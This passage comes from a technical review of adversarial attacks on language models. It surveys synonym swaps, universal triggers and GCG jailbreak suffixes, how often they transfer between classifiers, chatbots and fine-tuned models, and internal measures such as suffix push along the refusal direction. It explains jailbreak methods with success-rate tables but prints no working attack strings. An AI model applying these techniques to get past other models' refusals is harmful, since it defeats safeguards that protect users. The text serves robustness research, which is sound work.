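A perturbation that fools several models at once is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. Yuan and colleagues therefore attacked ensembles, averaging the scores of several models and looking for swaps that changed the average. They chose the ensemble members with a second genetic algorithm, which favored sets where, for every model in the pool, at least one member produced adversarial examples that transferred well to it.

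These ensembles transferred better to the remaining models than single sources did. In some cases they beat the average base rate, meaning they fooled targets more often than perturbations designed against a retrained copy of the target. The gains slowed after about six members. For AG News under PWWS, the best six were three word-level networks, two networks that used words and characters, and RoBERTa, so the algorithm picked a mixture of tokenizations without being instructed to. In most cases its ensembles also did better than those a senior researcher put together by hand.

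The researchers then derived a list of rules from the ensemble, each of which replaces one word with another when the right label is, for example, "positive". They tried every allowed swap in the training texts, recorded how far it moved the ensemble's scores toward a wrong label, and averaged the result for each pair of words. An attacker can apply the highest-ranked rules to a new text without querying the target.

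Three news texts altered in this way fooled all 63 models, which was far from typical. With up to 30% of the words changed, the rules succeeded on 69.0% of AG News texts on average over the 63 models, and on 33.0% for the BERT family. PWWS did about as well when aimed directly at each model (69.1% and 33.2%), but it needed about 176 queries per text. The genetic attack reached 82.4% and 65.5% but needed even more queries. Some of the rules' swaps would look odd to a reader. In one of the three texts a rule changed a president's title, and in another part of a company's name, though the topic of the article stayed the same.

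A simpler version of the rules uses no neural network. It relies on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than it would by chance. With two labels, the score for replacing *w* with *v* in a text labeled *z* is

$$h = [\text{PMI}(w,z) - \text{PMI}(v,z)] + [\text{PMI}(v,z') - \text{PMI}(w,z')]$$

where *z*′ is the other label. One rule for positive reviews replaces a word whose PMI is 6.478 with "positive" and 0 with "negative". Its synonym has the same two values the other way round, so the swap scores almost 13. Nothing about the two words' meanings would lead a reader to expect this. The training reviews just happen to use one word in praise and the other in complaints.

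These counting rules succeeded on 79.0% of film reviews and 39.6% of news texts, compared with 87.7% and 69.0% for the rules from the ensemble. This is good evidence for the shared fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues, at least for synonym swaps. An attacker who knows only the training data can fool most of these models on film reviews, so the models must have learned many of the same accidental associations. Other causes may matter more for news texts, where the success rate was lower.

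Yuan and colleagues repeated the procedure on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They tested the new rules on three models that weren't involved in finding them. The rules succeeded on 68.4% to 73.8% of inputs, about the same as TextFooler, an attack that queried each model around 24 times per input.

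### Universal triggers

Synonym swaps have to fit the text, whereas an appended trigger can be the same for every input, which is why researchers also call it a universal trigger. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for the trigger *t* that gave the lowest average loss over many inputs *x*:

$$\min_t\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(\tilde y, f(t;x))\big]$$

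where *ỹ* is the wrong answer the attacker wants and *f*(*t*;*x*) is the model's output on the input with the trigger in front. Their search method is an ancestor of GCG. On an LSTM that classified film reviews, three unrelated words cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, although the researchers had barred the search from using words that express sentiment.

To test transfer, they looked for single words to put in front of the second sentence in natural language inference. They chose the words using the averaged gradients of two source models, then tested them on a third model, which had the same design as one of the sources but different embeddings. Its accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 90.9% to 1% or less with each of the five best words. Accuracy fell by an average of 64 points on neutral pairs and 19 points on contradiction pairs.

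Some of the triggers behind this apparently near-perfect transfer were negation words. Putting one in front of the second sentence can make it contradict the first, in which case "contradiction" is a reasonable answer rather than an error. Other triggers were ordinary words, for which this explanation doesn't work. Wallace and colleagues found that the triggers matched known biases in the dataset, where certain words appear mostly in sentences with a particular label. All three models had learned from the same dataset, so a word that misled one could be expected to mislead the others.

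Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, show how much a trigger's meaning can contribute to an attack. They reran the attack on film reviews and allowed words that express sentiment. Gradient search cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%, but picking words at random and keeping the most damaging ones cut it to 11%. Repeating a common word of disapproval three times cut it to 38%. They didn't test the triggers on a second model, but negative words like these would probably transfer well, because any competent sentiment classifier should react to them.

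Transfer is much less regular when the attacker wants one specific output. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that answer questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Their trigger contained a false answer surrounded by optimized tokens, and it succeeded only if the model picked exactly that answer. For "why" questions, the trigger worked 31.6% of the time on the source and 49.7% of the time on a model with ELMo embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words. For "who" questions, another trigger worked 48.3% of the time on the source and only 4.2% of the time on the ELMo model. Searching against an ensemble for the "who" trigger lowered success on the original source to 34.4% but raised it on all three other models, including from 15.4% to 33.5% on one that read characters.

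In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) made triggers that read more like English. They searched over the inputs of a text generator instead of over individual tokens, so every candidate was text the generator could produce. Their eight-word triggers cut an LSTM's accuracy from 89.0% to 27.0% on positive reviews and from 82.6% to 8.6% on negative ones. The older method reduced accuracy more, but people judged 44% of the new attack texts natural, compared with 23% of the old ones and 83% of unaltered texts.

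When the researchers applied triggers designed against the LSTM to a BERT classifier, BERT's accuracy fell by 13.9 points on positive reviews and 51.2 points on negative ones. Triggers designed against BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41.3 and 25.3 points, respectively. BERT was harder to fool than the LSTM on positive reviews, as it was with synonym swaps, but easier to fool on negative reviews, so its resistance depends on the perturbation.

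Song and colleagues also moved triggers between two LSTMs trained on different collections of film reviews, and accuracy fell by 18 to 34 points. The weakness evidently isn't confined to one training set, though both sets come from the same genre. The triggers' meaning may again be part of the reason. The researchers barred sentiment words, but one trigger for positive reviews still describes an accident, which a classifier could reasonably treat as a sign of a negative review. Testing random phrases of the same length on the second model would have shown how much the search contributed.

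### Recent suffixes for language models used as classifiers

A general language model can also act as a classifier if a program compares the probabilities it assigns to words such as "yes" and "no". Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, looked for suffixes of four, six or ten tokens that would lower accuracy on five tasks at once. During the search, each position held a weighted blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, because weights can be adjusted gradually and whole tokens cannot. When the search ended, the program kept the token with the largest weight at each position. The suffixes could not include the label words.

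They searched for suffixes on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and tested them on Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and on TinyLlama. The largest drops came on the task of classifying whether two sentences mean the same thing. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the four-token suffix lowered Qwen2-1.5B's score by 28.1 points, TinyLlama's by 40.6 and Phi-1.5's by 45.3, so it apparently worked better on the two models it wasn't designed for.

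The suffixes probably lowered Phi-1.5's accuracy by switching the default answer of a model that wasn't really doing the task. Its accuracy fell by exactly 45.3 points with the six-token and ten-token suffixes as well, from 73% to about 28%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, all three suffixes lowered it by 14.1 points, from 57% to about 43%. In both cases the accuracies before and after add up to about 100%, as they would if the model gave every input one answer without the suffix and the opposite answer with it. With four worked examples in the prompt, the suffixes had no effect on Phi-1.5's accuracy at comparing sentences.

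Soor and colleagues also ran three older search methods, whose four-token suffixes changed Phi-1.5's accuracy on that task by only about one point, so not every odd string has the effect. But they didn't test random suffixes, which would have shown how easily the default changes, so the experiment is weak evidence that a suffix can disrupt the same reasoning in different models.

*FlipJev* (2026) includes the kind of control missing here. Its attack searches for one suffix per dataset by querying a model that returns decisions of a fixed type, such as true or false. Across nine datasets, the suffixes changed the decision on 114 of 264 documents not used in the search, while a neutral note of the same kind changed none. Eight of the nine suffixes contained a word for the negative answer, so they too may work partly by drawing attention to one of the options. These figures are for new documents,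 and a suffix that works on many documents may not work on many models.

### Text scoring models

Many language models produce a score instead of a label. A retriever scores passages to find the ones relevant to a search, a reranker orders a shortlist of them, and a reward model rates a chatbot's replies during training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked all three. An attack clearly succeeds when an irrelevant passage reaches first place, or when a reply that people rejected outscores the one they preferred.

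They ran a new search against each model instead of reusing perturbations found on another, so their results show which kinds of attack work widely, which is a weaker property than transfer. With up to 512 rounds of edits, three kinds of search succeeded at least 93% of the time on every type of model: random character and word edits, token swaps chosen using gradients, and plausible replacements suggested by a language model. The gradient-guided swaps took 16 edits on average to succeed against the retriever and 94 against the reward model.

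Training a model to resist one kind of attack often did little against the others. When Tamber and colleagues trained the reward model on gradient-guided swaps, the success rate of such swaps fell from 95.3% to 68.3%, but plausible replacements still worked 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%. Protection carried over especially poorly between edits to existing text and insertions of new text. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised its score 21.1% of the time with the ordinary reranker. Training against insertions cut this to 0.2%, while training on random edits raised it slightly, to 23.0%. Training against insertions also made the reranker slightly easier to fool with gradient-guided swaps.

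They also trained models to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. This gave only small and inconsistent gains, and on rerankers it made random edits and gradient-guided swaps slightly more effective. The gains should have been much larger if adversarial edits worked mainly because models are too sensitive to wording. Ordinary paraphrases probably don't resemble the strings that an adversarial search produces, so a model can learn to score paraphrases alike and still be affected by those strings.

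Larger models weren't reliably more robust. Among three reward models from the same series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and inserted sentences worked more often as model size increased.

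## Experiments on whether optimized suffixes transfer between chat models

Text classifiers trained on the same labeled data tend to learn the same accidental associations, which helps perturbations transfer between them. Chat models have less in common. Their developers train them on overlapping internet text, but each developer then adds its own training in what to refuse, which a suffix has to overcome to work as a jailbreak.

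The claim that suffixes transfer can mean that some suffixes found on open models also work on some other models, or that a suffix found on one model will usually work on another. A few successful suffixes are enough to prove the first, weaker claim. Testing the stronger claim takes many searches and many target models, and researchers have to count the searches that failed.

### Transfer to commercial chatbots in 2023

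Zou and colleagues ran GCG on four open chat models, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of Vicuna and Guanaco. These models share a tokenizer, so GCG could search for one suffix that worked on several models and 25 harmful requests at once. Two searches on the Vicuna models, with different random seeds, produced two suffixes, and a search on all four models produced a third. The researchers then added the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent them to other chat models. The table shows how often five commercial models complied.

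| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The suffix from all four models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
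| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures from this work, such as the 86.6% for GPT-3.5, are based on up to four attempts per request. PaLM 2 had more chances because its replies varied and the researchers checked eight per attempt. For the GPT and Claude models, they chose settings meant to give the same reply to the same input every time, so repeating the request without a suffix would have added little. A fair baseline would have tried each request with four arbitrary strings added. Still, the single suffix optimized on all four models raised compliance by 45.6 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 21.1 on GPT-4, which is strong evidence for the weak claim.

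The paper defines success as a reasonable attempt by the model to carry out the request, and notes that deciding this may take human judgment. The researchers used string matching, which is a rougher test, so some of the successes may have been useless to an attacker.

Zou and colleagues reported the success rate of the best of the three suffixes on each of six open models of similar size. The rate was close to 100% on several models and markedly lower on ChatGLM-6B. The near-perfect result on Pythia-12B is weak evidence of transfer, because simply telling the model to start by agreeing worked just as well.

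Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 complied much more often than Claude 2 partly because of Vicuna's origins. Vicuna's developers trained it on replies from ChatGPT, so it is partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and perturbations for image models are known to transfer well between a model and its copies. A good test would be to make similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and search for suffixes on those. The researchers found that suffixes from LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a set of black-box models, but that average doesn't show whether the suffixes work especially well on Claude. A content filter in Claude's chat interface may also have blocked some attempts before they reached the model.

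Searching for longer didn't always help. During the search on all four models, success on the commercial models rose for roughly the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, even though the loss on the source models kept decreasing slowly. This would be expected if later swaps mostly exploit peculiarities of the source models.

Some suffixes also contained readable fragments, including one that in effect told the model to begin with the search's target word. Zou and colleagues had the impression that such fragments were more common when the search covered several requests and models. Any model that follows instructions might respond to a fragment like this, so an optimized suffix may transfer partly because of its readable content. That can't be the whole explanation, since the plain instruction got GPT-3.5 to comply with only 5.7% of requests.

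### Thirteen open models and a stricter judge

Meade and colleagues tested the strong claim. They used the same source models in three combinations: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. For each combination they ran three separate searches and reported the average, so that the result would not depend on a single lucky search. Each search stopped when the loss was low enough or after 24 hours.

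Their 13 targets were two versions each of Gemma, Guanaco, Llama2, Starling and Vicuna, plus MPT-7B-Chat, OpenChat-3.5-7B and Koala-7B. They used Llama Guard to judge the replies and reported the results as excess success rates. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used in the search. This should have made transfer easier, because the suffixes had to work on a new model but not on new requests.

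Transfer was still patchy. Suffixes from two of the three combinations had some success on MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes from the Vicuna models had some on Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the mean excess success rate was zero. Since the researchers replaced negative values with zero, no suffix raised the success rate on these three models. With only 25 requests, a suffix that really worked 10% of the time would have about a 7% chance of never succeeding, so a single zero would be weak evidence, but several suffixes failed on several models.

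The researchers then searched for suffixes on the resistant models themselves, using each of the six Llama2, Gemma and Starling models alone and each family's two models together. None of these searches produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes from Llama2-7B-Chat didn't reliably work on Llama2-13B-Chat, or vice versa, even though the two models share a developer and a tokenizer.

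But many of these suffixes barely worked on their own source model. On Llama2-13B-Chat, the average excess was 4 points, and two of the three suffixes optimized on it never succeeded. Of the three suffixes optimized on both Llama2 models together, two got no harmful replies from either. When a suffix doesn't work on its source, its failure on another model is little evidence about transfer. These results are better evidence that GCG often fails on the Llama2 models than that working suffixes don't transfer between them.

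Meade and colleagues say that their findings don't contradict those of Zou and colleagues. They reproduced some of the earlier results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They leave open the possibility that some suffixes transfer to the resistant models, but claim that GCG seldom finds one and that its suffixes don't work on most other models.

Differences in method explain some of the gap too. Zou and colleagues reported the best of three suffixes on each open model, while Meade and colleagues reported the mean of three. If three suffixes succeed 60%, 3% and 0% of the time, the first method gives 60% and the second gives 21%. The low rate on GPT-4 is harder to interpret because Zou and colleagues had shown OpenAI their results before publication, and OpenAI may have changed its system before Meade and colleagues tested it. For this reason, and because outsiders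 don't know what filters a company uses, Meade and colleagues based their conclusions on open models.

### Preference optimization and fine-tuning

The developers of the three most resistant families had all used preference optimization for safety. This trains a model on comparisons between replies so that it favors the better ones. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate model to score replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't. With fine-tuning alone, a model only learns to imitate sample replies, some of which are refusals.

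Meade and colleagues compared Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β with five models that had only been fine-tuned. They trained three of the five themselves, starting from Llama2-7B-Chat's base model. DistilLlama2 was trained on Llama2-7B-Chat's replies, Saferpaca on general instructions plus 2,000 safety examples, and SelfAlign on examples that a language model generated under a few human guidelines.

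Without a suffix, these three looked safe. Averaged over five sets of unsafe requests, they gave harmful replies 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% of the time, compared with 0% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 1.0% for Starling-7B-β. But GCG reached high success rates on them within the first few steps, whereas it was slow and often failed on the preference-optimized models. The researchers also tried suffixes from 21 sources and looked at the best source for each target. Even the best source had almost no effect on the two preference-optimized models, but transfer to some of the fine-tuned models, such as Koala-7B and Saferpaca, was high.

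DistilLlama2 was trained on Llama2-7B-Chat's replies, starting from the same base model. It learned to refuse almost as reliably as Llama2-7B-Chat but did not become as resistant to suffixes. A low rate of harmful replies to requests without a suffix is therefore poor evidence of how a model will respond to a suffix optimized on another model.

It is less clear that preference optimization itself makes the difference. Meta gave Llama2-7B-Chat far more safety training of every kind than the researchers gave their three models, so the amount of training could matter more than the method. The pattern also has exceptions. GPT-3.5 had preference optimization, yet suffixes transferred to it better than to any other commercial model in 2023. OpenChat-3.5-7B had no preference optimization for safety but resisted the transferred suffixes.

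The system message, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, may have contributed. In these tests, Llama2, Starling and OpenChat received instructions to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna and Guanaco received instructions only to give helpful, detailed and polite answers. That might explain OpenChat's resistance, but it can't explain all of the results, because Gemma-7B resisted without any system message, and the researchers trained their three easily attacked models with the same message as Llama2.

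### Transfer with a different search method

GCG's failures might be specific to GCG. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) uses a search based on exponentiated gradient descent. The search assigns a probability to every token at every position in the suffix and adjusts all the probabilities together, whereas GCG swaps one token at a time. The paper uses 50 requests from each of four benchmarks and counts an attack as successful only if two separate models rate the reply as harmful.

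The table gives success rates over all 200 requests. The bottom row is for suffixes found on the target model itself, one per request.

| Source | Llama2 | Vicuna | Falcon | Mistral | MPT | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | – | 23.0% | 20.5% | 47.0% | 26.5% | 21.0% |
| Vicuna | 16.5% | – | 24.5% | 49.0% | 29.0% | 20.0% |
| The target itself | 20.5% | 31.5% | 50.5% | 60.0% | 45.5% | – |

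Suffixes found on Vicuna worked on Llama2 16.5% of the time, not far below the 20.5% for suffixes found on Llama2 directly. These are not excess success rates, so much of Mistral's 47% or 49% may have nothing to do with transfer, even though the results seem to show much better transfer than Meade and colleagues found.

The table gives some reason to suspect this. For the four targets that both sources share, changing the source moves the rate by at most 4 points, while changing the target moves it by more than 25. This could be because the suffixes exploit a weakness that the models share, or equally because some targets refuse less often in general. Sending each target the requests without suffixes would have distinguished these explanations. Biswas and colleagues also report limited success on GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude, so the new search didn't remove the contrast between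 older and newer commercial models already visible in 2023.

### Transfer from a model to its fine-tuned versions

Many companies fine-tune an open chat model for their own purposes. If suffixes carry over from the open model (the parent) to its fine-tuned versions, attackers can prepare them without any access to the company's product. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured this transfer for eight parents, each with five versions fine-tuned on general instructions, code or math problems.

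They ran GCG for 100 harmful requests in three ways, optimizing suffixes against the fine-tuned model itself, its parent, or Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B together. The table shows the average success rate across each parent's five fine-tuned versions.

| Parent | Found on the fine-tuned model | Found on its parent | Found on Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
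| Llama2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% |

Suffixes optimized on the parent model succeeded roughly a third to half as often as those optimized on the fine-tuned model itself. The type of fine-tuning made little difference. For Llama2-7B, suffixes from the parent worked between 21% and 27% of the time on all five versions, including those trained on code and math.

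Suffixes optimized on Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B worked well on versions of Llama2-7B but almost never on versions of Llama2-13B. This is better evidence of poor transfer within the Llama2 family than the earlier result, because these suffixes clearly worked on versions of one source model. DeepSeek-7B is an exception to the general pattern, since suffixes from the unrelated pair worked slightly better on its versions than suffixes from DeepSeek-7B itself. In a separate comparison that used one source at a time, Tan and colleagues found that a model's parent was consistently a better source than an unrelated model.

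The success rates are percentages of all 100 requests, and a suffix counted as a success only if it worked on both the parent and the fine-tuned model. Among suffixes that worked on the parent, the share that still worked after fine-tuning could therefore be much higher. The rates also aren't adjusted for requests the models would have answered without a suffix, which could matter because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

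Tan and colleagues also tried AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for jailbreaks that read more like ordinary text. Averaged over the eight parent models, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 60% on the fine-tuned models to 37% on the parents, while GCG's fell from 50% to 22%. AutoDAN kept more of its effect, as one would expect if meaning-level perturbations transfer better, but it was also the stronger attack on most of these models.

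*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Suffixes from three base models failed completely on versions adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On the undefended models, the same attack had succeeded on 89% of requests for Qwen-2.5-7B, 81% for Vicuna-13B and 38% for Llama-3-8B.

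However, they had trained the LoRA weights specifically to defend against suffixes. Part of the training steered searches toward suffixes containing certain rare tokens, which either lead to harmless replies or reveal the attack. So the result doesn't show how ordinary fine-tuning affects transfer. Tan and colleagues found that their own attack worked about as well on versions made with ordinary LoRA as on fully fine-tuned ones (72% and 69% for Llama2-7B), which suggests that LoRA itself doesn't hinder transfer.

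The success rates in *Snare* also leave out any jailbreak that the defense could trace by its rare tokens. This probably matters little for suffixes found on the base models, where nothing steered the attack toward those tokens. It matters more for the reported result that suffixes found on the defended models always fail on those same models. The attack produced 91 jailbreaks in about 300 attempts on them, but the defense traced every one, so none counted as a success. Some of these suffixes also worked on the undefended versions, so transfer between the two was not symmetric.

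### Irrelevant sentences in math problems

Some transferable perturbations aim to produce wrong answers rather than forbidden ones. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for short, irrelevant sentences that make models get math problems wrong, and called the method CatAttack. The best-known example is a remark about how much cats sleep. The added sentence doesn't change the problem's correct answer, so comparing the model's answer with the correct one is enough to check whether the attack succeeded.

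The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* describes a procedure in which GPT-4o proposed sentences, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve the altered problems, and a third model judged the answers. V3 was a cheap stand-in for the real targets, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers then tested the most effective sentences on models such as DeepSeek R1.

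*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports in its abstract that the likelihood of a wrong answer increased by more than 300% on R1 and on a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The sentence about cats alone more than doubled the chance of an error. A 300% increase strictly means four times as many errors, but the paper also describes the models as "more than 300% likely" to be wrong, and The Decoder reports a tripling. These figures are relative, so a model that normally gets 2% of problems wrong would get 6% wrong if its errors tripled.

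These models are closely related, since DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, and the Qwen model was trained on R1's outputs. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* therefore resembles the experiments on fine-tuned versions more than those between unrelated chatbots. Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* gives some sign of a wider effect. It mentions tests on Qwen 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 as well as V3, with the odds of an error rising by as much as 700% on some models. It also reports that when the answer stayed correct, the reply was at least twice as long in at least 16% of cases, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run.

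The sentences may work on many models because irrelevant text is generally distracting. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), researchers added 1 to 15 irrelevant statements, not designed against any particular model, to math problems. All six models tested became less accurate as the number of statements grew. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's share of correct steps fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen. Accuracy fell faster on problems with more steps.

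That experiment used more distractions than CatAttack and put them inside the problem, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. But it shows that a test of transfer needs randomly chosen irrelevant sentences as a control. If the sentences selected on V3 tripled R1's errors while random ones raised them by half, the selection would have transferred, but if both tripled them, it would have added nothing.

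CatAttack also has an easier goal than a jailbreak. It succeeds if the model gives any wrong number, while a jailbreak has to produce a specific kind of reply that the target's developer has trained it not to give. Perturbations for image models likewise transfer more easily when any wrong label counts as success. Distracting sentences can therefore transfer well even if optimized suffixes transfer poorly.

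### What "across architectures" covers

The open models in these experiments are nearly all decoder transformers, although papers on suffixes often say that the suffixes transfer across architectures. These models predict one token at a time, using a mechanism called attention to draw directly on every earlier token. Llama2, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral differ in size, tokenizer, training data and many details, but they share this basic design. The developers of the commercial models have published too little for readers to tell how far those models depart from it.

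ChatGLM-6B is a partial exception. It belongs to a family trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and it can use words on both sides of a position when reading a prompt. Zou and colleagues reported markedly lower success on it than on the other open models. Its design is only one of several possible reasons, because it also has a different tokenizer from the source models and was trained on a large amount of Chinese text.

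None of the experiments above included a state-space or diffusion language model, the clearest alternatives to the decoder transformer. A state-space model reads text in order and compresses it into a fixed-size summary. It still predicts the next token, so GCG's loss would apply unchanged. But the effect of a suffix would have to pass through the summary, and it is hard to predict whether that would weaken the effect.

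A diffusion language model starts with a blank reply and fills in many tokens at a time over several passes. GCG's loss assumes that each token depends only on those before it, so a search on a diffusion model would need a different loss. If the model writes the middle of the reply at the same time as the opening, an agreeable first sentence may have less influence on the rest.

The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues' tests of text classifiers, in which some synonym swaps transferred between LSTMs and BERT models, even though only BERT models are transformers. But those classifiers were trained on the same labeled texts, so the swaps may have relied on shared data in a way that a suffix for chat models can't.

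Testing existing suffixes on a state-space or diffusion model would take little compute because it requires no search on the target. A failure would be harder to interpret, since published models of different types usually also differ in tokenizer, training data and safety training. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to train two models with different architectures on the same data, with the same tokenizer and refusal examples, then search for suffixes on each and test them on the other.

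## Measurements inside models that predict transfer

Transfer rates show how often a suffix works on a second model, but not why. With open models, researchers can also measure what the suffix does inside the model. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the input. The activation at the last token before the reply is especially informative because the model uses it to predict the first word of the reply.

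Some studies measure how far an adversarial suffix moves one model's activations. Others give two models the same prompts and measure how similar their activations are. Either property may correlate with successful transfer without causing it. For example, two models from one developer probably have similar activations and similar safety training, and the training could be the reason an attack transfers between them. Interventions provide stronger evidence, because researchers change one of these properties and see whether the success rate changes.

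### Moving a model away from refusal

Ball and colleagues studied four models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. They ran GCG 100 times with different random seeds for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 trials per model. A Llama 3 model judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them. Nearly all of these trials test whether a suffix works on new requests to the same model. Ball and colleagues also call this transfer, but it differs from working on a second model.

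Their measurements start from the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is the average activation at the last token over *n* harmful prompts, minus the average over *m* harmless ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones, which supports the direction's name.

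Let *a* be the activation for a request alone and *a*′ the activation for the same request with a suffix. The suffix push is how far the suffix moves the model back along the refusal direction:

$$\text{push} = a\cdot v - a'\cdot v$$

The orthogonal shift is how far it moves the model in all other directions:

$$\text{shift} = \lVert a'_\perp - a_\perp\rVert, \qquad a_\perp = a - \frac{a\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

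Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If *v* = (1, 0), *a* = (5, 2) and *a*′ = (1, 5), the push is 5 − 1 = 4 and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 2 = 3.

Ball and colleagues also recorded *a*·*v*, the request's alignment with refusal before any suffix is added. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict success from the three measures together. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when that measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

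| Measure | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna. A one-standard-deviation increase in suffix push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama 3.2. Only the −0.18 estimate is too small to distinguish from zero.

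When Ball and colleagues tested the orthogonal shift alone, it had a positive coefficient on all four models. When they added the push to the regression, the shift's effect shrank on most models and turned negative on two of them. Suffixes that push a model a long way probably also move it sideways, so the shift's coefficient when tested alone included some of the push's effect.

The negative coefficients for the request's own alignment partly follow from arithmetic. If a suffix pushes two requests equally far, the one that started closer to refusal also ends closer to it. The outcome seems to depend on where the activation ends up.

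These are correlations, and the measurement is taken very close to the outcome. A model's activations at the last token should already differ depending on whether it is about to comply or refuse, so a large push could be either an early sign of success or a cause of it. However, the interventions by Arditi and colleagues make a causal role plausible.

Suffixes work hardly any better on requests that resemble the one they were found for. Ball and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each new request was to the suffix's original request, and calculated the marginal R², the share of the variation in success that this similarity accounts for by itself. It was at most 0.048, and at most 0.006 when they measured meaning with a separate embedding model, compared with 0.194 to 0.688 for the regression in the table. Some suffixes failed on their original request but worked on others.

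Ball and colleagues also tried two interventions. In the first, Vicuna reworded each request ten times, and versions closer to the refusal direction were only slightly harder to jailbreak. The correlation between the change in alignment and the change in success rate was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, explaining about 1% and 3% of the variation. Rewording may still have changed the success rate for other reasons. The intervention was also rough, since some rewordings put the request in a hypothetical setting, which changes more than its alignment. The second intervention acted on the push itself, through the search, and raised success on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to at most 2.1%.

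The evidence on transfer between models comes from one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 trials in each direction. For Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen, the regression resembled the one for Qwen's own suffixes, with coefficients of 1.34 for the push and −1.26 for the request's alignment. In the other direction, so few attacks worked that no measure had a significant effect. Ball and colleagues describe this asymmetry as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, so it may simply be a weak target. Testing suffixes from several other sources on both models would help separate the two explanations.

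### Crowding out the request

A suffix can affect the activation at the last token only through attention, because nothing else in a transformer moves information between tokens. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced this flow in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

They produced about 1,200 suffixes, using a single request to search for each one, and then tried them on 741 harmful requests. The more requests a suffix works for on the same model, the more universal they call it. Most suffixes worked for more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked for 20% to 60%.

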